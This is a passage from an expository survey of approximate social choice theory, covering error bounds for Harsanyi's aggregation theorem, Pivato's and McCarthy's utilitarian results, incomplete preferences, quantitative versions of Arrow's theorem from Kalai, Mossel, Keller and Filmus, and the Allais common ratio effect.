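Adding some constant b therefore brings the weighted sum within ε/2 + δ₀ + Σ aᵢδᵢ of ℓ₀. Replacing the affine utilities with the actual ones adds at most δ₀ + Σ aᵢδᵢ to the error, so u₀ is within ε/2 + 2δ₀ + 2Σ aᵢδᵢ of an aggregator of the actual utilities. When the individuals' utilities are exact, this is the earlier bound of ε/2 + 2δ₀.

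The new term contains the weights, which could be large. In the town, weights of 100 and errors of 0.01 make 2Σ aᵢδᵢ equal to 4, four times the length of the planner's scale.

### How much common ground is enough

A pair on which everyone agrees by a wide margin limits the weights. Suppose that for some x and y, every individual's ℓᵢ(x) exceeds ℓᵢ(y) by at least 2δᵢ + s, and that ℓ₀ lies between 0 and 1. Putting this pair into the duality inequality gives

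Σ aᵢ ≤ (1 + ε + 2δ₀)/s.

The table shows the result for ε = 0.02 and errors of 0.01 for everyone, including the planner.

| Smallest gap on the agreed pair | Spare margin s | Limit on the sum of weights | Limit on the oscillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 0.02 | 52 | 1.08 |
| 0.12 | 0.10 | 10.4 | 0.25 |
| 0.52 | 0.50 | 2.08 | 0.08 |
| 1.00 | 0.98 | 1.06 | 0.06 |

The first row guarantees nothing, because a constant already achieves an oscillation of 1. In the third row, the planner's actual utility is within about 0.07 of a weighted sum of the actual utilities plus a constant.

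The agreed pair helps by breaking ties. Suppose that everyone's gap on that pair is 0.52, and let x and y be any two lotteries between which everyone is indifferent according to the affine utilities. If we mix x with a 1/26 chance of the agreed better lottery, and y with a 1/26 chance of the agreed worse one, everyone prefers the first mixture by at least 0.02. That is enough to outweigh the errors, so ℓ₀ can favour the second mixture by at most 0.04. The agreed pair can account for at most another 1/26 of the planner's scale. The planner's preference for y over x is therefore at most (0.04 + 1/26) × 26/25, or about 0.08, the same limit as in the table.

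Nascimento prefers the planner's tolerance to individual thresholds because the bound with thresholds depends on the weights and requires comparing thresholds between people. An agreed pair removes both difficulties. If everyone's gap on it is at least 1 + r times their own threshold 2δᵢ, the oscillation is at most

ε + 2δ₀ + (1 + ε + 2δ₀)/r.

This compares each person's gap only with the same person's error. In the third row, r is 25.

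A shared disaster can supply the common ground. If the earlier flood, which Ann, Bob and the planner all value at −99, is added to the town's options, the planner still prefers a library with a 0.03% chance of a flood to the pool, by 0.97. Ann and Bob now prefer the pool by about 0.03, more than the errors could explain, so the planner's breach can be detected again. But this works only if the errors stay at 0.01. If they are 1% of each person's scale, adding the flood makes them a hundred times larger. With the tolerance still at 2% of the planner's scale, the limit on the oscillation is then about 6, while the planner's utilities for the three buildings differ by at most 1.

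If two people in a society of a million have exactly opposite utilities, no lottery is better than another for both. In the exact theorem, both are still indifferent between some lotteries, and these ties constrain the planner. When their utilities are uncertain, we can no longer identify most of these ties, and every planner passes the test with thresholds.

One remedy is to require that the planner find x at most ε worse than y whenever nobody finds x worse than y by more than 2δᵢ. Then ℓᵢ(x) ≥ ℓᵢ(y) for everyone implies ℓ₀(x) ≥ ℓ₀(y) − ε − 2δ₀. By Nascimento's theorem for exact utilities, ℓ₀ is within ε/2 + δ₀ of an aggregator with nonnegative weights, with or without common ground. The planner who prefers the library by 1 violates this condition whether Ann values the library at 0 or at 0.01. The stronger condition requires a larger tolerance. If everyone can lose 2δᵢ at once, a planner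 who adds up utilities with weights aᵢ meets it only if ε is at least 2Σ aᵢδᵢ.

### Planners who do not know people's utilities

A sceptic might object that nobody has access to other people's utilities, so a planner's weighted sum expresses only the planner's own opinions. One could reply that the Pareto condition describes an ideal, and that a planner can try to respect preferences without knowing them exactly. The error bound supports this reply when the errors are small compared with what everyone agrees on, but not when people's interests are almost entirely opposed, because then what counts as unanimous depends on the planner's guesses.

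Pivato (2010), in *Risky social choice with approximate interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, considers a planner who can assign probabilities to what people's utilities might be. The paper assumes that if the planner knew the true utilities, the social preference would satisfy expected utility, the Pareto condition and anonymity, and would not be indifferent among all lotteries. It also assumes that the planner's utility for an outcome depends on individual utility levels in the same way whatever the true utilities are, and that the planner's utility under uncertainty is its average across the possible cases. Pivato proves that the planner then maximises the sum of everyone's expected utility, given the available evidence.

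For example, suppose there is one dose of a painkiller. Bob would gain 5 units from it, and Ann would gain either 10 or 2, with equal probability. Ann's expected gain is 6, so the planner gives her the dose, although this is a mistake half the time. If the chance that Ann gains 10 were only 0.3, her expected gain would be 4.4 and Bob should get the dose. Pivato's planner therefore needs the correct probability distribution over people's preferences, but doesn't need to know the preferences themselves. The planner also needs a common scale for Ann's and Bob's gains, because the assumption about utility levels presupposes one.

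Letting people choose for themselves can avoid some errors. Suppose that Ann values one of two fruits at 0.8 and the other at 0.4, and the planner has no idea which is which. Either fruit has an expected utility of 0.6, but if Ann chooses, she gets 0.8. Pivato offers this as a reason for a utilitarian to value liberty even if freedom has no value in itself. Letting her choose helps only when the choice affects Ann alone, or nearly so, and does not help the planner decide whether she or Bob should get the painkiller.

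### Rough comparisons between people

A planner may also be unable to assign probabilities. Suppose the planner knows only that one unit of Ann's utility is worth between half a unit and two units of Bob's. One can then call a change an improvement if it raises the weighted sum for every ratio in this range:

- Ann gains 3 and Bob loses 1: an improvement, since Ann's gain is worth at least 1.5.
- Ann gains 1 and Bob loses 3: a change for the worse, since her gain is worth at most 2.
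- Ann gains 1 and Bob loses 1: no verdict, since her gain could be worth 0.5 or 2.

The Pareto condition settles none of the three. Pivato (2009), in *Social choice with approximate interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, argues more generally that even very weak assumptions about comparability yield a social ranking far more complete than the Pareto ranking.

How much rough comparisons help depends on the available options. Suppose that Ann and Bob can reach any pair of nonnegative utilities whose squares add up to at most 1. The Pareto frontier, where neither can gain without the other losing, is a quarter circle. A point on it remains acceptable if the absolute value of the frontier's slope there lies within the range of possible ratios. With ratios from 0.5 to 2, 41% of the arc remains acceptable. With ratios from 0.9 to 1.11, 7% does. As the range narrows to 1, only the utilitarian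 point, where Ann and Bob have equal utilities, remains.

If the frontier is straight, however, as when Ann and Bob must divide one unit of utility, every division remains acceptable as long as the range includes ratios on both sides of 1. A utilitarian gives everything to Ann if the true ratio is 1.05 and everything to Bob if it is 0.95. A small error in the ratio can therefore reverse the choice, but the loss is small. When the true ratio is 1.05, giving everything to Bob loses less than 5% of the best possible total.

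Pivato (2010) also shows why rough comparisons lead to a utilitarian ranking. An outcome describes each person's whole physical and psychological state, and a single incomplete ranking compares lotteries over such states, regardless of who is in them. The social ranking must respect unanimity, not depend on who is in which state, and satisfy a version of independence.

With Ann and Bob, the proof adds a coin toss to any social lottery to decide whether they swap places. Swapping makes no social difference, so by independence the lottery with the coin toss is as good as the original. With the toss included, Ann and Bob face the same prospect, an even mixture of their original ones. If this average prospect is better under one policy than under another, both people are better off under the first, so the planner must prefer it. Every social ranking that meets the conditions therefore agrees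 with the comparison of average prospects whenever they can be compared. Two such rankings can disagree only about policies whose average prospects can't be compared.

### Incomplete preferences

Some people may have no exact utility to measure, even with error. Suppose Ann cannot compare a strawberry with any gamble that gives a banana with probability between 60% and 80%. We can represent her preferences by the set of all utilities that give the strawberry a value between 0.6 and 0.8 on the fruit scale. She finds one lottery at least as good as another exactly when its expected value is at least as high under every utility in the set.

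Representing a preference by a set of utilities weakens completeness instead of approximating it. *Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem with Incomplete Preferences* (Danan, Gajdos and Tallon, 2015) extends Harsanyi's theorem to individuals and planners with such preferences. If the planner follows every unanimous preference, each of the planner's utilities is a weighted sum of one utility from each individual's set, plus a constant. The weights are nonnegative and may differ from one of the planner's utilities to another. The planner can therefore be undecided about how to weigh Ann against Bob even if both have complete preferences, as with the rough comparisons.

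The planner's preferences can also be more complete than those of anyone in the group. Suppose a group will share one kind of fruit, and Ann and Bob each have a set of values for the strawberry that runs from 0.6 to 0.8. A planner who values the strawberry at exactly 0.7 satisfies the Pareto condition, although nobody in the group would commit to that figure.

Kurata and Nakamura (2026), in *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk*, add a dual Pareto condition to prevent this. Suppose some people prefer policy A to policy B and the rest cannot compare them. Nobody then finds B at least as good as A, even though the preference for A is not unanimous. The condition requires that the planner not find B at least as good as A either. The planner may prefer A or reserve judgment.

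In the fruit example, neither Ann nor Bob can compare the strawberry with a 75% chance of a banana, so the planner must reserve judgment too. This rules out the single value of 0.7. To satisfy both conditions, the planner's set must run from 0.6 to 0.8, like everyone else's.

The conditions differ in which utilities they restrict. A "combination" in the table is a choice of one utility from each individual's set.

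| What the planner must respect | What follows |
|---|---|
| Unanimous weak preference | Every planner's utility is a weighted sum of some combination |
| Unanimous denial that x is at least as good as y | Every combination has a weighted sum among the planner's utilities |
| Unanimous strict preference, but only by not finding the worse lottery at least as good | At least one planner's utility is a weighted sum of at least one combination |
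| Unanimous indifference | Every planner's utility is one weighted sum minus another |

The sums may include a constant, and all weights are nonnegative. Danan and colleagues proved the first and last results, and Kurata and Nakamura the other two. Kurata and Nakamura assume that there are two outcomes that every utility of every individual ranks the same way. Like the agreed pair in the error bound, this pair prevents the terms of a weighted sum from cancelling out. But any strict gap is enough here, because their theorem has no errors that the gap must exceed.

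None of these conditions ensures that everyone's preferences count. Suppose Bob has a complete preference, with the strawberry at 0.7, while Ann is undecided between 0.6 and 0.8. A planner who copies Bob's preference satisfies both the ordinary Pareto condition and the dual one while giving Ann zero weight in every combination.

The dual condition also conflicts with impartiality. Suppose Ann and Bob each cannot compare a doctor's life with a musician's. One policy makes Ann a doctor and Bob a musician, and another does the reverse. Neither person can compare the two policies, so under the dual condition the planner must reserve judgment. But if only the lives people lead matter, an impartial planner should be indifferent, because the policies differ only in who leads which life. *Utilitarianism with and without expected utility* (McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas, 2020) uses an example of this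 form to reject the inference from individual to social incomparability. The dual condition is therefore more plausible when Ann's and Bob's indecision concerns separate personal tastes than when both apply a common standard of welfare.

### Utilitarianism without expected utility

McCarthy and colleagues go further and drop all the axioms of expected utility. Like Pivato, they start from a single ranking of prospects that applies to everyone, but it may be incomplete, discontinuous or in violation of independence. They impose three conditions on the social ranking:

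- If each person faces the same prospect in two social lotteries, the lotteries are equally good.
- If everyone is sure to end up with the same welfare as everyone else, society ranks lotteries as an individual would.
- Exchanging people's places in one branch of a compound lottery makes no difference.

The first condition uses only ties that hold whatever the utilities are, so errors in utilities do not affect it. McCarthy and colleagues prove that, for any individual ranking, exactly one social ranking meets all three conditions. This social ranking compares average prospects, meaning the prospects of someone equally likely to be each member of the population. If the individual ranking has an expected utility representation, this is equivalent to comparing sums of expected utilities. The proof is close to Pivato's.

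The social ranking can be very different if individuals violate independence. In one of their examples, an individual weights each unit of welfare by the square of the chance of getting at least that much. For four people, this rule gives the following values.

| Welfare of the four people | Total | Value of the average prospect |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 4 | 1 |
| 5, 0, 1, 1 | 7 | 0.8125 |
| 1, 1, 0, 0 | 2 | 0.25 |
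| 5, 0, 0, 0 | 5 | 0.3125 |

Moving the first two people from 1 and 1 to 5 and 0 is a social loss if the other two have 1 each, but a gain if they have 0 each. A utilitarian would ignore the two unaffected people and approve the change in both cases.

The Pareto condition fails as well. An individual of this kind is indifferent between a welfare of 1 for sure and a coin toss between 4 and 0, because each of the four units counts for a quarter. Suppose Ann and Bob both have 1 for sure, and we replace Bob's share with this coin toss. Both are indifferent to the change, but the value of the average prospect falls from 1 to 0.75. McCarthy and colleagues show that if their conditions hold for populations of every finite size, and the available lotteries are varied enough, Pareto conditions on the social ranking are equivalent to independence conditions on the individual one, at least for mixtures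 with rational probabilities.

They nevertheless call a wide class of these rankings "locally utilitarian". If the individual's valuation is smooth enough, then around any given lottery it behaves to first order like an expected utility, and the social ranking behaves like a sum of those utilities. For example, start with four people who each have a welfare of 1, and introduce a small chance t of 5, 0, 1 and 1. The value of the average prospect becomes

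1 − t/2 + 5t²/16.

The first two terms give the value a utilitarian would calculate using a utility that falls by 2 when welfare drops from 1 to 0 and does not rise when welfare exceeds 1. At t = 0.01, the utilitarian's value is 0.995 and the exact value is 0.99503. At t = 1, the utilitarian's value is 0.5 and the exact value is 0.8125.

The utility function also depends on the starting point. If two people have 0 and two have 5, the local utility rises at a constant rate from 0 to 5. The drop from 1 to 0 counts for 1 and the rise from 1 to 5 counts for 4. A change that a utilitarian would oppose at the first starting point is therefore attractive at this one. So a ranking can be locally utilitarian everywhere without being close to any single utilitarian ranking.

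To get closeness on the whole domain, we need a bound on the violation of independence. Suppose the individual's valuation U is within δ of an affine function for every prospect. An affine function's value at the average prospect equals the average of its values at the separate prospects, so U at the average prospect is within 2δ of the average of everyone's U. Ranking policies by the average prospect is then nearly the same as adding up utilities. The social ranking can still violate unanimity, but if everyone prefers one policy to another, U at the preferred policy's average prospect is at most 4δ below U at the other's. Neither bound depends on the size of the population.

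If we know only that a mixture's value is within ε of the same mixture of the values, the halving argument shows that, for n people, the value of the average prospect is within ⌈log₂ n⌉ε of the average value. For 1,000 people and ε = 0.02, this bound is 0.2. When there are only three levels of welfare and the scale gives exact values to gambles between the best and the worst, the earlier bound of δ ≤ ε limits the difference to 0.04 for a population of any size.

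## Arrow's theorem when cycles are merely rare

If voters choose their rankings independently and uniformly at random, a voting rule that satisfies IIA and rarely produces a cycle must be close to an IIA rule that never does. Every IIA rule that never produces a cycle has a dictator or fixes part of the ranking in advance, so tolerating a few cycles does not give us any attractive new rules. This kind of stability is more welcome in expected utility, where it lets us apply the theory to people who only roughly satisfy its axioms.

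The tolerance ε is now a probability, the share of profiles in which society's preferences form a cycle. The distance δ between two rules is the share of profiles in which they give different results. IIA holds exactly. Voters report no ties, so each has 6 possible rankings of three options instead of 13.

### One profile in 6ⁿ

A rule that meets Arrow's other conditions must produce a cycle in at least one profile. With n voters and three options, there are 6ⁿ possible profiles, and the theorem guarantees a cycle in only one of them. For 20 voters, that is one profile in about 3.7 quadrillion. If a sensible rule came close to this minimum, large electorates could ignore cycles.

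With three voters and three alternatives, majority voting produces a cycle in 12 of the 216 profiles, or 5.6%. This share rises with the number of voters towards a limit of 8.8%, which Guilbaud calculated in 1952, according to Koehler and Mossel's *A Phase Transition in Arrow's Theorem* (2020).

Some rules reach the minimum. Keller (2010) describes one in *A Tight Quantitative Version of Arrow's Impossibility Theorem*. Society always ranks B above A. It ranks B above C unless every voter prefers C to B, and it ranks C above A unless every voter prefers A to C. A cycle then requires every voter to have the ranking ACB, which happens in exactly one profile. But with 20 voters this rule returns the ranking BCA in all but about two of every million profiles, so the votes almost never affect the outcome.

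### The rules that never cycle

To measure how far a rule is from never cycling, we need to know which rules never cycle. Mossel (2009), in *Arrow's Impossibility Without Unanimity*, gives the complete list for rules that satisfy IIA when there are no ties. Each rule on it divides the options into groups and always ranks the groups in the same order. Within a group of three or more options, society copies one voter's ranking or its exact reverse. Within a group of two, it may use any method that lets either option win. With three options, this leaves three kinds of rule:

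- Society always has the same ranking.
- One option always comes first, or always comes last, and the voters decide between the other two by any method.
- Society always has one voter's ranking, or always its reverse.

A rule can avoid cycles without being close to a dictatorship. For example, a rule that always ranks C last and decides between A and B by majority never cycles. Any single voter ranks C last in only a third of profiles, so the rule differs from every dictatorship in at least two thirds of them. The rule violates weak Pareto, since C stays last even if every voter ranks it first, so Arrow's theorem does not apply.

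Allowing ties lengthens the list of functions that satisfy Arrow's conditions, because a dictator who is indifferent between two options can leave the choice to others. Mossel and Tamuz (2009), in *Complete Characterization of Functions Satisfying the Conditions of Arrow's Theorem*, compare this to a chain of command in which a chief executive decides first and, if she is indifferent, a subordinate or a staff vote may decide. They expect the longer list to help prove quantitative theorems that allow ties.

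### Neutral rules

*A Fourier-theoretic perspective on the Condorcet paradox and Arrow's theorem* (Kalai, 2002) proved the first quantitative theorem, for three options and neutral rules, which treat all options alike. The distance from such a rule to the nearest dictatorship is at most a constant times ε, whatever the number of voters.

By IIA, society's choice between A and B depends only on the voters' answers to "Is A better than B?" Write +1 for yes and −1 for no, and let f be the function that turns the n answers into society's answer. By neutrality, the same f gives society's answers to "Is B better than C?" and "Is C better than A?", and reversing every voter's answer reverses society's. Society has a cycle exactly when its three answers f₁, f₂ and f₃ are the same. The expression (1 + f₁f₂ + f₂f₃ + f₃f₁)/4 is 1 in that case and 0 otherwise, so its average over all profiles is the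 probability of a cycle.

A voter gives the same answer to the first two questions only if their ranking is ABC or CBA. The product of the two answers is therefore +1 for these two rankings and −1 for the other four, so it averages −1/3. If society copies one voter, all three products in the expression average −1/3, and the probability of a cycle is zero.

For any other neutral rule, we can write f as a weighted sum of products of votes. The squares of the weights add up to 1, and neutrality allows only products of an odd number of votes. With three voters, for example, the majority is ½(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − x₁x₂x₃). Let w be the sum of the squared weights on single votes, which is 3/4 here. Products of three votes are less correlated between one question and the next than single votes are, with an average of (−1/3)³ = −1/27, and longer products are less correlated still. The probability of a cycle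 is therefore at least

¼[1 − 3(w/3 + (1−w)/27)] = (2/9)(1−w).

For three voters and majority rule, this gives 1/18, which is exactly the 12 profiles in 216.

If cycles never occur, w must be 1. Then f is a weighted sum of single votes, and because it takes only the values +1 and −1, it must depend on a single vote. If cycles occur in a share ε of profiles, 1−w is at most 4.5ε. A theorem of Friedgut, Kalai and Naor then shows that f is within a distance proportional to 1−w of one voter's answer.

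Kalai's bound also covers balanced rules, which rank each of any two options above the other in exactly half of profiles. The proof does not extend to all rules, because a rule may have a fixed bias towards some options, which makes its rankings of different pairs agree or disagree for reasons unrelated to any voter.

### Two influential voters

*A Quantitative Arrow Theorem* (Mossel, 2009) removed the assumption of balance by using the idea of a pivotal voter. A voter is pivotal for a pair of options if changing that voter's answer would change society's answer, given how everyone else votes. Salvador Barberà had shown that if one voter can be pivotal for A against B, and another for B against C, some profile produces a cycle.

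Majority voting among Ann, Bob and Dana can produce a cycle. Suppose Dana ranks the options CBA, from best to worst, while Ann and Bob both prefer A to C. Society then ranks A above C. Suppose also that Bob prefers A to B and Ann prefers B to C. Ann is pivotal for A against B because Bob and Dana disagree about that pair, and Bob is pivotal for B against C because Ann and Dana disagree about it. Ann can still choose between ABC and BAC, and Bob between ABC and ACB. If Ann chooses BAC and Bob chooses ACB, society ranks B above A and C above B, which completes the cycle.

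The same construction works for any rule that satisfies IIA. We choose the answers on the third pair so that the two pivotal voters can answer either way on their own pairs and still have consistent rankings. They can then make society's answers on those pairs match its answer on the third.

To turn this into a probability, Mossel uses each voter's influence, the probability of being pivotal when everyone votes at random. Suppose that Ann's influence on A against B and Bob's on B against C are both above s. If the two events were independent, both voters would be pivotal with probability above s². The answers on the two pairs are correlated, but by the reverse hypercontractivity inequality, the probability is still at least s³. At least one of the 36 possible combinations of Ann's and Bob's rankings then produces a cycle, so cycles occur with probability at least s³/36. For s = 0.1, this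 bound is 1 in 36,000.

In a large electorate, each voter may have little influence. With 10,000 voters, each voter's influence on a majority decision is about 0.008, so the bound is only about 1 in 70 million, while the true probability of a cycle is close to 8.8%. Mossel therefore treats rules without influential voters separately. For these rules, one can replace the votes on each pair with normally distributed variables, much as the normal curve approximates a vote count. Among rules with given probabilities for each pairwise result, those that decide each pair by a threshold number of votes produce the fewest cycles, apart from a small approximation error. Even these rules produce cycles with a probability that does not shrink as the electorate grows, unless one option is almost always first or last.

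The remaining case has one influential voter. Fixing that voter's ranking leaves a rule without influential voters, so the previous argument applies to each of the six possible rankings. Either some ranking leads to cycles with a probability that does not depend on n, or the whole rule is close to a rule on Mossel's list.

### How small the tolerance must be

The table shows how often a rule for three options can cycle while the theorems still guarantee that it is within δ of a rule that never cycles. K and C are positive constants, and C differs from row to row.

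| | Rules covered | Sufficient tolerance |
|---|---|---|
| Kalai | Neutral or balanced | δ/K |
| Mossel | All that satisfy IIA | exp(−C/δ²¹) |
| Mossel, depending on n | All that satisfy IIA, for δ below about 0.03 | δ³/(36,000n³) |
| Keller | All that satisfy IIA | Cδ³ |

The second and fourth bounds also hold for k options if we replace δ with δ/k². Only the third bound depends on the number of voters.

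Mossel's general bound is extremely small, at exp(−C × 10²¹) for δ = 0.1. If C were 1, this would be below the trivial bound of 6⁻ⁿ for every electorate of fewer than 5 × 10²⁰ people. The bound that depends on n is more useful for committees. With 100 voters and δ = 0.03, it allows cycles in about 7.5 profiles in 10¹⁶, which is far above 6⁻¹⁰⁰.

Keller's bound has the right form, since no bound can be better than cubic by more than logarithmic factors. Suppose 10,000 people vote and society always ranks B above A. It also ranks B above C unless at least 5,117 voters prefer C to B, and C above A unless at least 5,117 prefer A to C. Each exception has a probability of about 1%, so the rule is about 0.01 away from one that always puts B first. A cycle requires both exceptions, which tend to exclude each other because only voters with the ranking ACB contribute to both. They occur together with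 a probability of about 3.5 in a million, compared with 100 in a million if they were independent. If the threshold is 5,065 votes instead, the distance rises to about 0.1 and the probability of a cycle to about 0.25%. A tenfold increase in distance thus makes cycles roughly 700 times as common, so Kalai's linear bound cannot hold for all rules.

Keller's constant, however, is far too small for the bound to be practical. Keller's new argument covers rules that are very close to fixing society's choice between some pair of options, and relies on Mossel's theorem for the rest. For three options, the bound is the smaller of δ³/50,000 and a constant obtained by applying Mossel's bound at a distance of 2⁻⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰³. Mossel's bound is therefore still better for any distance that one could measure. Both theorems imply that the necessary share of cycles does not vanish as the electorate grows, but neither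 gives a realistic estimate of that share.

### Why unanimity hardly matters

Weak Pareto rules out a fixed ranking in the exact theorem but rules out almost nothing in the approximate version, because random voters in a large group are almost never unanimous. *Classification aggregation* (Filmus, 2026) shows this with a problem in which a group must assign objects to categories without leaving any category empty.

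Suppose a committee assigns four employees to three shifts. Each member proposes an assignment that covers every shift, and the committee decides on each employee separately, just as IIA requires a separate decision on each pair of options. Maniquet and Mongin proved that if the result always covers every shift, and the committee follows its members whenever they agree about an employee, then one member must dictate the result.

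Now suppose that the committee puts the first employee on the morning shift, the second on the afternoon shift and the other two on the night shift, and moves an employee only if all members agree on a different shift. This rule respects unanimity. If ten members make random proposals, they agree to move a given employee with probability 2/3¹⁰, so the committee leaves a shift empty less than once in 7,000 cases, even though the rule is far from a dictatorship.

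A similar rule exists for rankings. Society ranks A above B and B above C, except that it follows any unanimous preference between two options. This rule satisfies IIA and weak Pareto and has no dictator. It produces a cycle only if everyone prefers C to A but voters disagree about both other pairs. With three voters, cycles occur in 12 of the 216 profiles, as often as under majority rule. With 20 voters, they occur in fewer than one profile in a million, but society has the ranking ABC in all but about three profiles in a million.

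To exclude such rules, we must require society's decisions to vary. Mossel's theorem leaves only dictatorships if, for any two options, society ranks each above the other in a large enough share of profiles. Filmus's theorem does the same for classification. If the committee almost always covers every shift and no employee nearly always gets the same one, then the committee's decision on each employee almost always follows one member's proposal, possibly with the shifts relabelled, for instance with mornings and nights exchanged. The tolerance does not depend on the number of members. Individual proposals need not be uniformly distributed, but every permitted assignment must have positive probability and the distribution must treat the shifts alike.

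### Other constraints on collective answers

Filmus's proof relies on a general theorem by Alekseev and Filmus (2025), in *Approximate Polymorphisms of Predicates*. It concerns groups that answer several yes-or-no questions, where some combinations of answers are inconsistent. In Arrow's case, the questions compare pairs of options and the inconsistent combinations are cycles. Each individual's answers are consistent, and the group answers each question separately, possibly with a different rule for each. By the theorem, if the group's answers are almost always consistent, its rules are close to rules that make them always consistent. This holds whichever combinations are inconsistent, and for every distribution of individual answers that gives each consistent combination a positive probability.

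A special case is a yes-or-no version of Ulam's question about approximate solutions of equations. Blum, Luby and Rubinfeld showed in 1990 that if f(x+y) = f(x) + f(y), with addition modulo 2, for all but a share ε of pairs (x, y), then f differs from an exactly additive function on at most a share ε of inputs.

The theorem can fail if the group must use the same rule for every question. Alekseev and Filmus take an example from earlier work by Chase and colleagues, adapted here to traffic. A large group has to say whether a road is open, whether a bridge is open and whether drivers need a detour, which they do unless both are open. Suppose each person says at random whether the road and the bridge are open. About half the group will say yes to each of the first two questions, and about three quarters to the third.

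The group now adopts one rule for all three questions. If at most 60% of the members say yes, the group says yes only if Ann and Bob both do. If more than 60% say yes, the group says yes if either of them does. In almost all cases, the group therefore declares the road or the bridge open only if Ann and Bob both say it is, and calls for a detour if either of them does. These answers are consistent. Yet a single rule that always gives consistent answers to all three questions must be a dictatorship, and this rule differs from every dictatorship on the first question in at least about a quarter of cases. If each question can have its own rule, the group can always be consistent while giving nearly the same answers, by requiring both Ann and Bob to say yes for the road and the bridge but at least one of them for the detour.

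The exact solutions are not always dictatorships. Suppose a group decides which objects belong together by asking its members about each pair. Filmus finds that either some answers are fixed in advance or the rule is a kind of oligarchy, in which the group says two objects belong together only if every member of a certain set says so.

In Alekseev and Filmus's proof of the general theorem, the tolerance shrinks like one over a tower of exponentials (2 to the power 2 to the power 2 and so on), and the tower gets taller as the required distance gets smaller. For questions with more than two answers, the proof also requires that each question have some consistent combination of answers that stays consistent however the answer to that question is changed. Four employees and three shifts meet this condition, because whichever employee's shift is changed, the other three can cover all the shifts.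 Three employees and three shifts do not, so Filmus proves that case differently.

### Relaxing independence or honesty

A similar result holds if we require a full ranking and relax IIA slightly instead. Suppose a rule always produces a ranking and agrees with some IIA rule in all but a share η of profiles. The IIA rule can cycle only where the two differ, so it cycles in at most a share η of profiles. For small enough η, both rules are therefore close to a rule on Mossel's list.

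Falik and Friedgut (2012), in *Between Arrow and Gibbard-Satterthwaite*, relax a variant of IIA in which an option's position in the social ranking may depend only on the positions that voters give it. Only constant rules and rules that rearrange one voter's ranking in a fixed way satisfy this condition exactly. A rule whose violations add up to ε is at a distance of at most a constant times k⁸ε from one of these, where k is the number of options. Because ε is summed over all voters, a total of 0.01 with 1,000 voters allows an average of only 0.00001 per voter.

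Under the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, a rule that chooses a single winner from three or more options is a dictatorship if every option can win and no voter can ever gain by misreporting their ranking. In the approximate versions, a rule that allows only a few profitable misreports must be close to one that allows none. *A Quantitative Version of the Gibbard-Satterthwaite Theorem for Three Alternatives* (2011) used Kalai's theorem in its proof, and Isaksson, Kindler and Mossel covered neutral rules with more than three options. *A quantitative Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem without neutrality* (2011) then removed the neutrality assumption.

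### Voters who are not random

Real voters do not choose their rankings uniformly and independently. If they did, landslides would hardly ever happen. Among 10,000 such voters, C would win at least 52% of the vote against B only about three times in 100,000. The assumption makes every contest extremely close, which is when majority cycles are most likely. (How often they occur in real elections is an empirical matter.)

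Mossel's theorem also covers non-uniform distributions if voters are independent and each ranking is as likely as its reverse, though the bound gets worse as the least likely ranking becomes rarer. The exponent of δ is 21 when that ranking has probability 1/6, as in the uniform case, and 203 when it has probability 0.05. The more general inequalities in *On reverse hypercontractivity* (2011) extend the theorem to independent voters with any common distribution that gives every ranking a positive probability. Keller's sharper bound does not extend directly, even to Mossel's symmetric distributions.

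However, the conclusion means less when voters tend to favour the same ranking. Suppose that each of 1,001 voters independently has the ranking ABC with probability 0.40 and each of the other five rankings with probability 0.12. Each voter then prefers A to B, B to C and A to C with probability 0.64 each. Majority voting returns ABC with a probability of more than 1 − 10⁻¹⁸, so it almost never cycles. This agrees with the theorem, because majority rule is extremely close to a rule that always returns ABC. But majority rule returns ABC because the voters favour it, and the distance between the two rules doesn't show whether a ranking is popular or imposed. The theorem therefore rules out the escape only where pairwise contests could go either way.

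If some rankings never occur, the theorem does not apply. For example, suppose an odd number of people vote and nobody puts B last. Only voters with the ranking ABC prefer A to B, and only those with CBA prefer C to B. Either a majority shares one of these two rankings, and society adopts it, or B beats both other options, so there can be no cycle.

The assumption that voters are independent matters too, since voters influence one another and follow the same news. Koehler and Mossel study a model in which the probability of a profile is proportional to exp(−βD/n), where D is the number of pairs of options that two voters rank differently, summed over all ordered pairs of voters. Voters are independent when β is 0 and agree more as β rises, although each ranking remains equally likely for any one voter. In a large electorate, majority voting on three options produces cycles with the following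 probabilities.

| β | Probability of a majority cycle |
|---|---|
| 0 | 8.8% |
| 0.5 | 3.9% |
| 0.7 | 0.9% |
| Above 0.75 | Approaches 0 |

Koehler and Mossel prove that an approximate version of Arrow's theorem still holds below 0.75. A rule that satisfies IIA and is not close to one on Mossel's list produces cycles with a probability that does not shrink as the electorate grows. Above 0.75, the probability of a majority cycle falls exponentially with the number of voters, so majority voting escapes the theorem. Its result is not fixed in advance, because the model favours no option and each one wins half of its contests against any other.

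This works only if the agreement extends across the whole electorate. Koehler and Mossel also consider voters in pairs, such as couples, who are influenced only by their partners. In that model, the approximate version of Arrow's theorem holds for every β, however strongly partners tend to agree.

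## How far people and voting rules depart from the axioms

The stability theorems require an upper limit on the tolerance ε, but experiments with lotteries give only lower limits. The average answers in one large study, for example, imply that ε is at least about 0.06 on a scale from 0 to 1. No finite set of choices gives an upper limit without further assumptions. For voting, researchers have scored common rules on more than a thousand real elections, but no theorem shows that a rule with a high score must be close to a dictatorship.

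### The common ratio effect

The best-known test of independence consists of two choices:

- a sure 3,000, or an 80% chance of 4,000
- a 25% chance of 3,000, or a 20% chance of 4,000

Dividing the chances of winning in the first choice by four gives the second. By independence, anyone who takes the sure 3,000 should therefore also take the 25% chance of 3,000. Maurice Allais devised problems of this kind in 1953, and Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky put this one to respondents in Israel in 1979. In their experiment, 80% took the sure sum but 65% took the 20% chance of 4,000, according to Echenique and Tserenjigmid (2026), in *Robust Testing of the Allais Paradox by Paired Choices vs. Paired Valuations*. This pattern is the common ratio effect. (Chambers and Echenique give the figures as 82% and 83%, but those belong to a different pair of problems in Kahneman and Tversky's paper.)

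Someone who prefers a sure 3,000 to an 80% chance of 4,000, but prefers a 20% chance of 4,000 to a 25% chance of 3,000, violates independence. If 4,000 is worth 1 and nothing is worth 0, the first choice values 3,000 at more than 0.8. Exact reduction would then value a 25% chance of 3,000 at more than 0.2, but the second choice values it at less than 0.2. The violation may be slight, since the two values could lie just above and just below 0.2.

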